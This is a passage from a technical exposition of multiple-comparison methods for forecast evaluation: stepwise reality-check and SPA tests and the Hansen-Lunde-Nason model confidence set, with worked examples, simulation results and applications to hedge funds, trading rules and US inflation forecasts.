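1. Compute each rival's t-statistic against the benchmark.
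2. Draw bootstrap samples of dates, and compute every rival's t-statistic in each one, centred on zero as in the reality check.
3. In each bootstrap sample, take the largest value among the rivals still under test. The 95th percentile of these maxima is the critical value.
4. Reject the null for every remaining rival whose t-statistic exceeds the critical value, and move those rivals to the list of better models.
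5. If step 4 rejected anything, return to step 3 without the listed rivals. Otherwise stop.

If the first round rejects nothing, the method stops and gives the same result as a studentised reality check. It is therefore no more likely than that check to find at least one good model, but once it has found some, it can find more. Sture Holm's 1979 method improves on the Bonferroni correction in the same way, comparing the smallest of ten p-values with 0.05/10, the next with 0.05/9 and so on. Holm's method has to allow for the worst possible dependence among the tests, whereas the bootstrap estimates the dependence from the data.

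### Why the error rate still holds

The critical value cannot rise from one round to the next, because in every bootstrap sample the largest of seven values is never larger than the largest of the ten that include them. The familywise error rate stays at or below 5% even when the critical value falls.

To see why, suppose that four of the ten rivals are better than the benchmark and six tie with it. Only the six can cause a false rejection. Until the first false rejection, the researcher has removed only rivals that are truly better, so all six are still being tested and the critical value is at least 2.39, the value for six rivals alone. The largest of six independent t-statistics exceeds 2.39 only 5% of the time. Any later false rejections don't affect the familywise error rate, which is the probability of making at least one.

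Romano and Wolf proved the result for dependent rivals in long samples, whichever nulls are true. White had proved it for the reality check only when no rival is better than the benchmark.

The same example shows where the extra rejections come from. If the researcher kept the critical value at 2.57 throughout, the six tied rivals would cause a false rejection only 3.0% of the time, and the stepwise method puts the unused two percentage points to work. The gain in Romano and Wolf's simulations depended on how many rivals were better. With 40 investment strategies, 100 dates and a 10% error rate, the studentised test found the following average numbers of better strategies:

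| Strategies better than the benchmark | Found in one step | Found in all steps |
|---|---|---|
| 6 of 40 | 2.2 | 2.3 |
| 20 of 40 | 7.4 | 7.8 |
| 40 of 40 | 14.7 | 17.1 |

They also raised the nominal level of the one-step test until its actual error rate matched that of the stepwise test, and the one-step test then found nearly as many strategies. A researcher can't do this with real data, since the right level depends on which rivals are truly better. In some of their designs without studentising, the right level was above 70%.

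### Studentising a stepwise test

Without studentising, the rounds after the first can matter much more. In another design, 20 of the 40 strategies were better than the benchmark, and the best ones were also the most variable. In the first round, the unstudentised test found 9.0 of them on average and the studentised test 9.7. After all the rounds, the unstudentised test had found 13.7 and the studentised test 10.6. The most variable strategies had set a very high critical value in the unstudentised test, but they were good enough to exceed it. Once the test had identified them, the critical value fell sharply for the less variable ones.

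This case is an exception to the usual advice to studentise, and a researcher can't know beforehand whether her data resemble it. Romano and Wolf still preferred studentising, partly because it spreads power more evenly across the competing strategies and partly because the unstudentised test rejected too often when the data were autocorrelated. With such data and every strategy tied with the benchmark, the unstudentised test had a familywise error rate of 15% to 18% at a nominal 10%, compared with 5% to 7% for the studentised test.

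They applied both versions to 105 hedge funds with complete monthly returns from January 1992 to March 2004, using the risk-free interest rate as the benchmark. With the unstudentised test, they found no fund that beat the benchmark. The best fund's average return was 1.70% a month above the risk-free rate, below the critical value of 2.12, which a few very volatile funds had pushed up. When they removed the five most volatile funds, the critical value dropped to 1.48 and the same fund exceeded it.

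The studentised test found six funds in its first round, with a critical value of 5.25. A seventh fund, with a t-statistic of 5.24, passed in the second round, but the next, at 5.11, did not. Removing the five volatile funds left this list unchanged. None of the seven was among the ten funds with the highest average returns. The fund with the largest t-statistic, 10.63, earned about 0.51% a month above the risk-free rate, less than a third of the highest average, 1.70%.

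A critical value of 5.25 is far above the 3.3 that the normal approximation gives for 105 independent funds. This is probably because Romano and Wolf re-estimated each standard error in every bootstrap sample, and those estimates vary a lot with 147 autocorrelated months. Hansen keeps the original estimate instead. Both approaches are valid in long samples. The treatment of autocorrelation made a larger difference. When Romano and Wolf treated the returns as independent over time, the list grew from seven funds to 34.

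### Adding Hansen's recentring

The stepwise method removes only the models that have already beaten the benchmark. Poor models stay in the test until the end, with their relative performance centred on zero as though they might match the benchmark. Corradi and Swanson (2011), in *The White Reality Check and Some of Its Recent Extensions*, credit the method with tighter control of irrelevant models, but this seems overstated because a poor model still raises the critical value in every round.

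Hsu, Hsu and Kuan (2010), in *Testing the predictive ability of technical analysis using a new stepwise test*, fixed this by using Hansen's recentring rule when computing the critical value in each round. Moving a poor rival's centre below zero can't raise the largest value in any bootstrap sample, so their stepwise SPA test never has a higher critical value than the stepwise reality check on the same samples. Its list of models that beat the benchmark therefore includes every model on the reality check's list, and sometimes more. They proved that in long samples the familywise error rate is exactly 5% if at least one rival ties with the benchmark. The stepwise reality check's error rate is below 5% if any rival is worse than the benchmark.

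Their simulations used 1,000 days of artificial returns, with zero as the benchmark. The expected return was positive for a ninth of the series, zero for another ninth, and negative for the rest. The table gives the results of the studentised tests at the 5% level.

| Number of series | Test | Better series found in one step | Found in all steps | Familywise error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | Stepwise reality check | 95.4% | 95.6% | 0.8% |
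| 90 | Stepwise SPA | 98.8% | 99.4% | 4.8% |
| 900 | Stepwise reality check | 84.0% | 84.6% | 0.4% |
| 900 | Stepwise SPA | 92.0% | 94.3% | 3.4% |
| 9,000 | Stepwise reality check | 65.0% | 65.6% | 0.6% |
| 9,000 | Stepwise SPA | 78.6% | 82.5% | 1.6% |

With 9,000 series, the later rounds of the stepwise reality check added almost nothing, because the first round removed only about 650 series and the critical value for the remaining 8,350 was nearly the same. In the stepwise SPA test, recentring took nearly all of the 7,000 poor series out of the calculation, so the critical value depended on about 2,000 series in the first round and about 1,200 in the second.

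The design favours recentring because the poor series had expected t-statistics of about −5, far below Hansen's threshold. With 9,000 series split equally among the three groups, the stepwise SPA test found 72.6% of the better series and the stepwise reality check found 67.8%. Both tests were also too cautious with so many series, as each made a false rejection only 1.2% of the time when all 9,000 tied with the benchmark.

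Hsu and colleagues then tested 16,380 technical trading rules, which generate buy and sell signals from past prices, on nine stock indices. They treated a higher return as a lower loss, kept zero as the benchmark and deducted 0.05% per trade. For each index, they tested the rules on the index's returns before the launch of an exchange-traded fund that tracks it (a fund that trades like a share), and on the fund's returns afterwards. Before the launch, the stepwise SPA test found profitable rules for seven of the nine indices, including 269 for an index of small US growth companies and 797 for an index of emerging markets. Afterwards, it found them for only two of the nine funds, those for Malaysia and Mexico.

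They interpreted this as a sign that the funds had made the markets more efficient, but acknowledged that shorter samples may also explain part of it. The Malaysian and Mexican funds each had 2,453 days of returns, while the other seven had between 566 and 1,406, and a stepwise test returns an empty list when there are too few data to reject any hypothesis. The result also depended on the test statistic. For the Malaysian fund, the test found 55 rules using average returns and none using studentised average returns.

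### Better than which benchmark?

A list of this kind contains the models that beat one benchmark, so if the benchmark is weak, the list can include models far from the best. Suppose a researcher has inflation forecasts from six models for 250 dates. Model W always forecasts the average inflation rate of the past fifty years. The table gives each model's average loss and its t-statistic against each of three possible benchmarks. For simplicity, every difference between two average losses has a standard error of 0.10, and the critical values are those for independent t-statistics.

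| Model | Average loss | t-statistic against W | t-statistic against D | t-statistic against A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | 10.0 | 7.0 | benchmark |
| B | 1.05 | 9.5 | 6.5 | −0.5 |
| C | 1.50 | 5.0 | 2.0 | −5.0 |
| D | 1.70 | 3.0 | benchmark | −7.0 |
| E | 1.90 | 1.0 | −2.0 | −9.0 |
| W | 2.00 | benchmark | −3.0 | −10.0 |

With W as the benchmark, the critical value for five rivals is 2.32, and the test statistics for A, B, C and D all exceed it. Once those four are removed, the critical value for E alone is 1.645, and E still does not pass. D is therefore on the list of models that beat W, although its average loss is 70% higher than A's, a difference of seven standard errors.

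With D as the benchmark, A and B pass in the first round. The stepwise reality check then stops without adding C, because C's t-statistic of 2.0 is below the critical value of 2.12 for the three remaining rivals. The stepwise SPA test recentres E and W, whose t-statistics are below Hansen's threshold of −1.85. This lowers the critical value to about 1.65, so C is added to the list.

The list is empty when A is the benchmark, but A may not be the best model, since B is only half a standard error behind. The list also can't include the best model when that model is the benchmark.

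Hsu and colleagues repeated their tests of trading rules with a measure that subtracts from each rule's return what it would have earned from its average exposure to the market. For a rule that holds the index on 80% of days and bets against it on 20%, the measure subtracts 60% of the market's average return above the risk-free rate. This in effect replaces the benchmark of zero with a passive investment that has the same average exposure. For the Brazilian index before the fund's launch, the number of profitable rules fell from 117 to none, so there was no longer evidence that any of them did better than holding the index with the same exposure. For the emerging markets index, whose average return was close to zero, the number rose from 797 to 917.

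A benchmark-based list is useful when the benchmark matters in its own right, for example because it is the method already in use or the return on cash. Romano and Wolf also suggested using the stepwise test in reverse, to find all the forecasts that are worse than a simple one, such as the latest inflation rate, and then averaging the rest. In both uses, there is at least a 95% chance in long samples that every listed model really differs from the benchmark in the stated direction. However, a good model may be missing from the list of those that beat the benchmark because the data were too noisy to support a rejection. Noisy data instead leave more models in the model confidence set, which Hansen, Lunde and Nason (2009), in *The Model Confidence Set*, designed to contain the best model with a chosen level of confidence.

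## The model confidence set (2003 to 2011)

### The best models and the search for them

When there is no natural benchmark, a researcher may want to know which of her models could be the best. Hansen and colleagues define the set of best models, M*, as all candidates with the lowest expected loss, so it contains more than one model only if there is a tie. M* depends on the loss function and the list of candidates, and it gives no information about models outside that list. The candidates can also be survey forecasts, trading rules or medical treatments, provided the researcher can score them all on the same scale.

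A model confidence set (MCS) is a set of models, computed from the data, that contains all of M* with a stated probability (its coverage), such as 90%. Like a confidence interval, it varies from sample to sample and is larger when the data are less informative.

To build one, the researcher needs an equivalence test, which tests whether all the models in a group have the same expected loss, and an elimination rule, which names the model to drop when the test rejects. She then proceeds as follows:

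1. Start with all the candidates.
2. Test at level α, for example 10%, whether all the remaining models have equal expected loss.
3. If the test does not reject, stop. The remaining models are the MCS with confidence 1 − α.
4. If the test rejects, drop the model that the elimination rule names and return to step 2.

The stepwise tests of Romano and Wolf remove the models that have beaten the benchmark, whereas this procedure removes the models that look worst. If it hasn't stopped earlier, it stops when one model is left, because there is nothing left to compare.

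### Why repeated testing does not accumulate errors

With 20 candidates, the researcher may carry out 19 tests, each at the 5% level. In long samples the 5% risks of a mistake do not add up, because the only mistake that affects coverage is dropping one of the best models, and only one of the tests carries a risk of that.

Suppose that two of six models tie for the best and the other four are worse. The null hypothesis of equal expected loss is false as long as any of the four worse models remains in the group. Rejecting it is then correct, and with enough data a sensible elimination rule will remove one of the worse models. Once all four are gone, the null is true, and the test has a 5% chance of rejecting it and dropping one of the best models. If the test does not reject, the procedure stops, so there is no further chance of dropping one.

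If three models tied for the best, a false rejection at this point would lead to another test on the remaining two, which might drop a second best model. As in the stepwise tests, this does not increase the familywise error rate, because a false rejection has already happened.

Hansen and colleagues turned this into a theorem by assuming that, in the limit of long samples, the equivalence test rejects a true null with probability at most α and a false null with probability 1, and the probability that the elimination rule selects a best model for elimination while worse ones remain is 0. Then the probability that the MCS contains every best model is at least 1 − α in the limit, and the probability that it contains any given inferior model goes to 0.

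They also proved a stronger result for the case in which only one model is best. As the sample grows, the probability that the MCS contains only that model approaches 1, whatever α the researcher chose. In the limit, the procedure removes every inferior model first, which leaves only the best model and nothing to test it against. When several models tie for best, the last test still has a risk α of wrongly removing one of them, however large the sample.

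These limits assume that the researcher fixes the list of candidates and the sample size in advance. *Sequential model confidence sets* (2024) points out that the guarantee is for a single look at the data, so if someone recomputes the set every month as new outcomes arrive, the sets do not have 90% coverage over all the months together.

### Statistics for the equivalence test

The test has to combine many differences in average loss into one number. Let L̄ᵢ be the average loss of model i over the n dates, m the number of models still in the group and L̄ the average of their m average losses. There are two natural t-statistics:

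tᵢⱼ = (L̄ᵢ − L̄ⱼ) / (its standard error), and tᵢ = (L̄ᵢ − L̄) / (its standard error).

The pairwise statistic tᵢⱼ is the Diebold–Mariano statistic for models i and j, and tᵢ compares model i with the average of the group. In their 2011 article, Hansen and colleagues based two tests on them:

T_max = max over i of tᵢ, and T_R = max over i and j of |tᵢⱼ|.

T_max can test equality even though it is one-sided, because the models' expected deviations from the group's average loss add up to zero. If no model has an expected loss above the average, none can have one below it, so all the models have the same expected loss.

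Each statistic has its own elimination rule. With T_max, the researcher drops the model with the largest tᵢ. With the range statistic T_R, she drops the model with the largest tᵢⱼ against any other model, which is the worse model of the pair that produced T_R.

The six inflation models from the benchmark example show the procedure at work. Their average losses were 1.00 for A, 1.05 for B, 1.50 for C, 1.70 for D, 1.90 for E and 2.00 for W, and every difference between two of them had a standard error of 0.10. If the six models' losses are independent and equally variable, the normal approximation gives these results at the 5% level:

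| Models left | T_max | Critical value | T_R | Critical value | Model dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D, E, W | 7.36 | 2.39 | 10.0 | 2.85 | W |
| A, B, C, D, E | 7.43 | 2.33 | 9.0 | 2.73 | E |
| A, B, C, D | 6.33 | 2.24 | 7.0 | 2.57 | D |
| A, B, C | 5.48 | 2.13 | 5.0 | 2.34 | C |
| A, B | 0.50 | 1.96 | 0.5 | 1.96 | none |

Both statistics give the set {A, B}. The stepwise test with W as the benchmark listed A, B, C and D because all four beat W. The MCS leaves out C and D because they are significantly worse than the best models, and keeps B because the data can't distinguish B from A.

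Another option is a quadratic statistic, which uses all the differences at once. The researcher forms m − 1 independent contrasts between the models' losses, such as each model's loss minus the first model's, and computes

T_Q = n × X̄′ Σ̂⁻¹ X̄,

where X̄ is the vector of the contrasts' averages and Σ̂ is an estimate of their long-run covariance matrix. When all the models are equal, T_Q follows a chi-squared distribution with m − 1 degrees of freedom in long samples. For 100 models, Σ̂ has 4,950 distinct entries, far too many to estimate well from a few hundred dates.

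Hansen, Lunde and Nason (2003), in *Choosing the Best Volatility Models*, an earlier application of the method, avoided the covariance matrix with a semi-quadratic statistic, which adds up the squared t-statistics of all the pairs:

T_SQ = sum over all pairs i < j of tᵢⱼ².

They used T_R and T_SQ to compare 55 models of the daily volatility (the typical size of daily price movements) of a fund that tracks the S&P 500. Over 802 days, with squared-error loss, the 90% set contained 23 models with T_R and 19 with T_SQ. With absolute-error loss, both statistics left only one model, probably because absolute errors are less sensitive to a few very large errors.

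### Matching the elimination rule to the test

Hansen and colleagues left T_SQ out of the statistics they recommended in 2011 because a test can reject equality even when there is very little evidence against any one model. Suppose 20 models have independent, equally variable losses. Ten have average losses 1.3 standard errors above the group's average, and ten are 1.3 standard errors below it. T_Q is then 20 × 1.3², or 33.8, which exceeds the 5% critical value of 30.1 for 19 degrees of freedom, so the test rejects. T_SQ is exactly ten times T_Q here and rejects as well. But the largest tᵢ is only 1.33, well below the critical value of 2.81, and 20 equally good models would usually produce a larger one by chance.

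Hansen and colleagues compare this to a regression in which an F-test rejects the hypothesis that all the coefficients are zero, although no single coefficient is significant. If the researcher drops the worst-looking model anyway, she may drop one of the best models because it performed poorly by chance.

Their 2003 simulations show how often this happens. They generated losses for 100 models over 250 dates, with 50 models tied for the best and the other 50 worse by three standard errors of a model's average loss. At a nominal 90%, the set contained all 50 best models 90.8% of the time with T_R and 44.0% of the time with T_SQ. The sum of squares stays significant while a fair number of inferior models remain, so the test keeps removing models even when the worst-looking one may well be one of the 50 best. However, the sets from T_SQ contained fewer inferior models. About 82% of the models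 in them were among the best, compared with 60% for T_R.

With T_SQ, each best model individually still had a 98.1% chance of staying in the set. In 2003, Hansen and colleagues described the guarantee as applying to any given best model, and T_SQ easily met it in this design. In 2011 they required the set to contain all the best models at once, which is much harder when there are 50.

The 2011 article introduced a condition called coherence. Under this condition, the probability that the test rejects and the elimination rule then selects one of the best models for removal must be no higher than the probability that the test would reject if all the models in the group were equally good. *Conditional Method Confidence Set* (2025) explains that the underlying requirement is for the researcher to be sufficiently sure that the method she eliminates is not one of the best.

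T_max and its elimination rule remove a best model only if its tᵢ is the largest in the group and exceeds the critical value. A best model's expected loss is never above the group's average, so its tᵢ is less likely to exceed the critical value than it would be if all the models were equal. This makes T_max and its rule coherent, and the same argument works for T_R with the 2011 rule. In 2003, Hansen and colleagues had paired T_R with the rule that belongs to T_max, which sometimes picked a model that was not responsible for the rejection.

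Quadratic statistics can also be made safe, but this can take many more tests. Before dropping a model, the researcher would have to test every smaller group within the rejected one, except those inside a group she has already accepted. With 20 models, there are more than a million groups of two or more.

Hansen and colleagues used coherence to extend the coverage guarantee to finite samples. They argued that the MCS contains all the best models with probability at least 1 − α if, for every group of models, the probability that the test rejects and the elimination rule names a best model is at most α. But *Locally minimax optimal confidence sets for the best model* (2025) found a gap in the proofs. Their assumptions cover only groups fixed in advance, but the group tested at each step depends on the data.

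Suppose A is the best of three models and X and Y are worse. The procedure can eliminate A in the first test, in a later test against X alone, or in a later test against Y alone. Each error may have a probability of at most 5%, but the errors occur in different samples, so their probabilities add up and the total could exceed 5%. The long-sample theorem still seems to hold when the list of candidates is fixed. There are then finitely many groups of models, and for each group that contains an inferior model, the probability of choosing a best model for removal goes to zero. In short samples, support for the guarantee comes mainly from simulations.

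### The bootstrap

The critical values in the six-model example assume independent losses. With real forecasts, the distributions of T_max and T_R depend on the correlations between the models' losses, and the researcher estimates them with a block bootstrap. Hansen, Lunde and Nason (2010), in *Appendix*, the supplement to the 2011 article, set out the calculation for T_max:

1. Draw blocks of dates as White did, but with all the blocks the same length. Repeat this B times, for example 1,000, and use the same draws for every model and every step of the procedure.
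2. For each model, compute its average loss in the real sample, L̄ᵢ. In each bootstrap sample, compute its average loss over the drawn dates and subtract L̄ᵢ. The result is the model's sampling error in that bootstrap sample.
3. Take the models still in the group. In each bootstrap sample, subtract the group's average sampling error from each model's own. If three models have errors of 0.04, 0.01 and −0.02, their average is 0.01, and the relative errors are 0.03, 0 and −0.03.
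4. For each model, square its relative errors, average them over the B samples and take the square root. This is the standard error of L̄ᵢ − L̄.
5. Divide each model's L̄ᵢ − L̄ by its standard error to get tᵢ. The largest is T_max.
6. In each bootstrap sample, divide the relative errors by the same standard errors and record the largest, T*_max.
7. The p-value is the share of bootstrap samples in which T*_max is larger than T_max.
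8. If the p-value is below α, drop the model with the largest tᵢ and return to step 3. Otherwise stop.

Step 7 in the supplement reverses the inequality, defining the p-value as the share of samples in which T_max is larger than T*_max. A program that followed this step would give a p-value of 0.99 where the correct one is 0.01, so it would keep all the models when the data clearly separated them and drop models when they looked alike. The 2003 paper prints the inequality correctly.

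From step 3 onwards, the researcher needs only the average losses and sampling errors from step 2, so she doesn't have to resample again. For T_R, she uses the differences between two models' sampling errors instead of the relative errors.

Unlike Hansen's test of superior predictive ability, the model confidence set procedure does not require deciding which models are poor. Its null hypothesis is that the remaining models have equal predictive ability, so the bootstrap centres them all on zero, and elimination removes the poor ones.

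The theory behind the bootstrap requires the loss differentials to be stationary, but not the losses themselves. Errors can grow in a turbulent decade as long as they grow similarly for all the models. Hansen and colleagues advise caution when the forecasts depend on estimated parameters, especially if one model is a special case of another.

### A p-value for every model

A set at one confidence level doesn't show how close each model came to being included or excluded. Hansen and colleagues therefore give each model an MCS p-value, and the model is in the set at level α exactly when its p-value is at least α. To compute these values, the researcher keeps eliminating models until only one remains and records the p-value of each equivalence test. A model's MCS p-value is the largest p-value among the tests up to and including the one that led to its removal. The last remaining model gets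 an MCS p-value of 1.

In the article's illustration, the tests give these p-values for the first eight models to go and for the last one left:

| Order of removal | p-value of the test | MCS p-value | In the 95% set? | In the 90% set? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | no | no |
| 2 | 0.04 | 0.04 | no | no |
| 3 | 0.02 | 0.04 | no | no |
| 4 | 0.03 | 0.04 | no | no |
| 5 | 0.07 | 0.07 | yes | no |
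| 6 | 0.04 | 0.07 | yes | no |
| 7 | 0.11 | 0.11 | yes | yes |
| 8 | 0.25 | 0.25 | yes | yes |
| last | 1.00 | 1.00 | yes | yes |

The sixth model shows why the running maximum is necessary. Its own test has a p-value of 0.04, but a researcher working at the 5% level would have stopped at the fifth test, where the p-value was 0.07, and never reached the sixth. At the 10% level, she would have rejected at both tests and stopped at the seventh. Because the MCS p-values never fall as the procedure goes on, a 95% set always contains the 90% set from the same calculation.

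An MCS p-value is not the probability that a model is the best. In the six-model example, W, E, D and C have MCS p-values of practically zero, B has 0.62 and A has 1.00. A has 1.00 only because it was the last model left, and it would have the same value however small its lead over B. Every comparison therefore has a model with an MCS p-value of 1.00, even if all the models are equally good.

### Simulations and a programming error

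The main simulations in the 2011 article used 250 dates, a 90% confidence level and 10, 40 or 100 models. Hansen and colleagues spaced the models' expected losses evenly from best to worst, over a range of λ standard errors of a single model's average loss. They varied λ from 0, where all the models have the same expected loss, to 40. They also varied the correlation between the models' losses, and ran each setting 2,500 times.

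*Corrigendum to “The Model Confidence Set”* (Hansen, Nason and Lunde, 2014) reported that a programming error had affected both these simulations and the inflation application. The program had used T_min, the smallest tᵢ, instead of T_max, the statistic named in the article. T_min measures how far the best-looking model is below the group's average, and T_max measures how far the worst-looking model is above it. According to *reproducing HLN2011*, an independent replication in R, the cause was a wrong sign.

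With ten equal models and constant variance, the 90% set contained all ten between 88.4% and 89.8% of the time, depending on the correlation. With 100 equal models, the range was 87.0% to 88.0%. These figures should also hold for T_max, because the simulated losses are symmetric and the smallest and largest t-statistics therefore behave alike when all the models are equal. When the losses had strongly clustered volatility, the set contained every model more often, between 93% and 95% of the time with ten models and about 97% with 100.

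The table gives the results for 100 models with constant variance. Whenever λ is above 0, only one model is the best.

| λ | Average size of the set, uncorrelated losses | Coverage | Average size of the set, correlation 0.95 | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 97.0 | 88.0% | 97.2 | 87.5% |
| 5 | 59.9 | 97.5% | 15.0 | 97.6% |
| 10 | 32.3 | 97.3% | 7.9 | 98.0% |
| 20 | 17.0 | 97.5% | 4.0 | 99.2% |
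| 40 | 8.8 | 98.1% | 2.1 | 99.8% |

At λ = 5 with uncorrelated losses, the set kept about 60 models on average, 59 of them inferior. Neighbouring models differ by only a twentieth of a standard error, so no method could reliably identify the best one from 250 dates. Correlation makes the models easier to separate, because when they all do badly on the same dates, the shared losses cancel out of the differentials. A correlation of 0.95 reduces the standard error of a difference by a factor of about 4.5, and the set shrinks to 15 models. Forecasts of the same variable usually have highly correlated losses, so the right-hand columns may be closer to practice.

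The set sizes probably don't apply to T_max. A rough calculation, using the normal approximation and always dropping the worst-looking model, reproduces the figure of about 60 for T_min at λ = 5 with uncorrelated losses. For T_max it gives about 95. At the start, the worst and best models are both almost four standard errors from the group's average loss. After the researcher drops about five of the worst models, the next worst is only three standard errors above the average, and T_max is no longer significant. The best-looking model is still more than three standard errors below the average then, so T_min continues to reject until the researcher has dropped about 40 models and the average has fallen.

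Another set of simulations, also run with T_min, showed how much data the procedure needs. There were ten models, and the inferior ones had an expected loss 0.2 higher than the best, which is a fifth of the standard deviation of the loss on a single date. When only one model was best, it took about 800 dates to eliminate the other nine. When two or five models tied for the best, it took about 500 dates to eliminate the rest. With still more data, the average size of the set fell slightly below the number of best models, because the last test compares only equally good models and has a risk of α of wrongly eliminating one, however much data there is.

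### Forecasts of US inflation, 1970 to 1996

The article's main application settled part of a dispute among economists. In 1999, James Stock and Mark Watson found that the Phillips curve, which relates changes in inflation to unemployment or other measures of economic activity, forecast inflation better than a no-change rule. In 2001, Andrew Atkeson and Lee Ohanian found that no version of the Phillips curve forecast better than that rule.

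Hansen and colleagues compared 19 monthly inflation forecasts by squared error. Sixteen came from Phillips curves with different measures of activity, and one came from an autoregression, which uses only past inflation. The other two were no-change forecasts, one repeating the past month's inflation rate and the other the past year's. The researchers split the data at the end of 1983, as Stock and Watson had done, and estimated the parameters on a rolling window to keep the differentials stationary. The table shows how many of the 19 forecasts remained in each set. Because of the programming error, all the sets were computed with T_min.

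| Measure of inflation | Confidence level | 1970–1983 | 1984–1996 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer price index | 75% | 7 | 18 |
| Consumer price index | 90% | 9 | 19 |
| Consumer spending deflator | 75% | 9 | 18 |
| Consumer spending deflator | 90% | 13 | 19 |

The earlier period included the high inflation of the 1970s and its sharp fall in the early 1980s, which separated the good forecasts from the bad. For consumer prices, the seven forecasts that survived at the 75% level all came from Phillips curves, based on measures such as building permits, industrial production and employment. But the version with the level of the unemployment rate had an MCS p-value of only 0.034. After 1983, inflation was low and steady, the forecasts were hard to tell apart, and nearly all of them survived. An earlier version of the study, *Model confidence sets for forecasting models* (Hansen, Lunde and Nason,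 2005), reported the same contrast between the two periods.

The dispute arose because the two sides used different no-change forecasts. Stock and Watson had compared their models with the monthly rule, which is a noisy predictor of inflation over the next year, while Atkeson and Ohanian had used the yearly rule. After 1983, the yearly rule had the lowest average loss of all 19 forecasts for both measures of inflation. Before 1984, it did poorly on consumer prices, with an MCS p-value of 0.006.

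The article states that the monthly rule is never in the MCS, but this is true only at some confidence levels. For 1984 to 1996, its MCS p-values are 0.122 for consumer prices and 0.113 for the spending deflator, so it is outside the 75% sets but inside the 90% sets. It was the first model due for elimination, but the first equivalence test did not reject at the 10% level. The procedure therefore stopped with all 19 forecasts in the set, although the monthly rule's root mean squared error on consumer prices was 2.14, compared with 1.21 for the yearly rule.

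In a second comparison, Hansen and colleagues grouped the autoregression, the two no-change rules and the Phillips curve with unemployment with 20 forecasts that pooled information from many economic series. The monthly rule's MCS p-value for 1984 to 1996 was then 0.000 for both measures, although its forecasts and the outcomes had not changed. A model's MCS p-value depends on the group it is in, because the other models determine both the average it is compared with and how noisy that average is.

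### What a large set means

When all 19 forecasts remain in the set, there was too little evidence to reject the hypothesis that they are equally good, but they may still differ. The procedure keeps a model until the data show it to be inferior, so a model can stay in the set because it is good or because its losses are too noisy to judge.

In the volatility study, the NAGARCH(2,2) model had an average squared-error loss of 2.01, compared with 1.53 for the best model. Only four of the 55 models had a higher average loss. Yet the 90% set based on T_R included it and excluded 32 others, 28 of which had lower average losses. Hansen and colleagues attributed this to the variability of its performance relative to the other models, which made it hard to tell whether it was bad or merely unlucky. Being in the set is therefore only weak evidence for a model, though exclusion is fairly strong evidence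 against one.

A large set can still show what the surviving models have in common. In the second application of the 2011 article, which the programming error did not affect, Hansen and colleagues compared 25 regressions that explain the interest rate set by the US central bank. They scored the regressions on how well they fitted data from 1979 to 2006, not on their forecasts. Under their basic measure of fit, the 90% set contained 13 regressions, a number they called somewhat disappointing. But these were exactly the regressions that included the previous quarter's interest rate. The data showed clearly that the previous rate matters, though they did not settle which measures of inflation and economic activity belong with it.

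They attributed the size of this set partly to the data and partly to the strictness of the guarantee. A researcher willing to lose, say, one or two of the best models can use a looser error rate and get a smaller set, but can no longer claim that the set contains all the best models with 90% probability.

*The Model Confidence Set package for R* (2014) describes large sets as the usual result in practice, and its software can combine the remaining forecasts into one. Hansen and colleagues had already suggested this in 2003, using equal weights if there are too many forecasts to estimate better weights. The researcher can then add the combined forecast to the candidates and run the procedure again. If it is better than the forecasts it combines and the data are informative enough, the combined forecast should be the only one left in the set.

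Large sets are also less useful for deciding whether a model is acceptable. *Quantifying Protocol-Induced Uncertainty in Comparative Predictive-Model Evaluation* (2026) examined forecasts of daily particulate air pollution at European monitoring stations, one to seven steps ahead. For each station, the study took the model that won on a single split of the data and checked whether it fell outside the 90% MCS when the evaluation moved through time. With three models, the winner fell outside the set for at least one of the seven horizons at 16.9% of stations, but for at least four horizons at only 0.24%. With nine models, it fell outside for at least four horizons at 1.4% of stations. A rule that rejects a winner only when it falls outside the set on most horizons would therefore almost never reject one. The study attributes this to the width of the sets, not to the quality of the winners.

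## Why the procedures disagree on the same forecasts

A very noisy model can survive a comparison, as NAGARCH(2,2) did. It can also change which other models survive, in ways that depend on the procedure. Even with only three models, five ways of building a set can give four different sets from the same losses.

### Three models, one of them noisy

Suppose a researcher has 250 forecasts from each of three models, A, B and C, with average losses of 1.00, 1.20 and 2.00. A and B are variants of the same model. Their losses rise and fall together, so the difference between their averages has a standard error of only 0.05. C is a different kind of model that occasionally makes a very large error, so the difference between its average loss and that of A or B has a standard error of 0.65. The researcher wants a 90% model confidence set.

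| Comparison | Difference in average loss | Standard error | t-statistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| B against A | 0.20 | 0.05 | 4.00 |
| C against A | 1.00 | 0.65 | 1.54 |
| C against B | 0.80 | 0.65 | 1.23 |

The smallest difference, between A and B, is by far the most significant, and A is almost certainly better than B. The 90% confidence interval for the difference between A and C runs from −0.07 to 2.07, so C could be anything from slightly better than A to much worse.

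The p-values below use the normal approximation and the correlations implied by the three standard errors. C's large errors dominate its differentials with A and B, so those two differentials have a correlation of 0.997. The differential between A and B is almost uncorrelated with either.

### What T_R and T_max do with the same losses

The range statistic T_R is the largest of the three t-statistics, 4.00. The 10% critical value is about 1.96, so the test rejects equality with a p-value of about 0.0001. The elimination rule drops B, the worse model of the pair that produced the statistic. For the two models left, the statistic is 1.54 and the critical value is 1.645. The p-value is 0.12, so the procedure stops and keeps A and C.

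T_max compares each model's loss with the group average, which is 1.40. C is 0.60 above the average with a standard error of 0.43, so its t-statistic is 1.39. A and B are below the average, with t-statistics of −1.84 and −0.92. T_max is the largest of the three, 1.39. The critical value is about 1.69 and the p-value is 0.18, so the test does not reject and all three models stay in the set. If it had rejected, the researcher would have dropped C, the model that T_R keeps.

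C makes B harder to eliminate here in two ways. C's high loss raises the group's average loss, so B looks better than average although it is clearly worse than A. C's noise also enters the average with a weight of one third, which raises the standard error of B's deviation from that average to 0.22, more than four times the standard error of B's difference from A.

To find the MCS p-values, the researcher keeps eliminating models until one is left. With T_max, she eliminates C at a p-value of 0.18 and then compares A with B, which gives a p-value of 0.00006. A model's MCS p-value is the largest p-value found up to its elimination, so B's is also 0.18. The T_max set therefore contains both B and C or neither, whatever the confidence level. With T_R, B has an MCS p-value of 0.0001 and C has one of 0.12.

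Whether B stays in the set under T_max depends on C's average loss not being too high. If C's average loss were 2.30 instead of 2.00, T_max would be 1.85 with a p-value of 0.07. The researcher would drop C, compare A with B, and then drop B as well, even though A's forecasts, B's forecasts and the outcomes had not changed.

The conflict can't arise between two models, because T_max and T_R are then the same number. The average of models i and j is (L̄ᵢ + L̄ⱼ)/2, so

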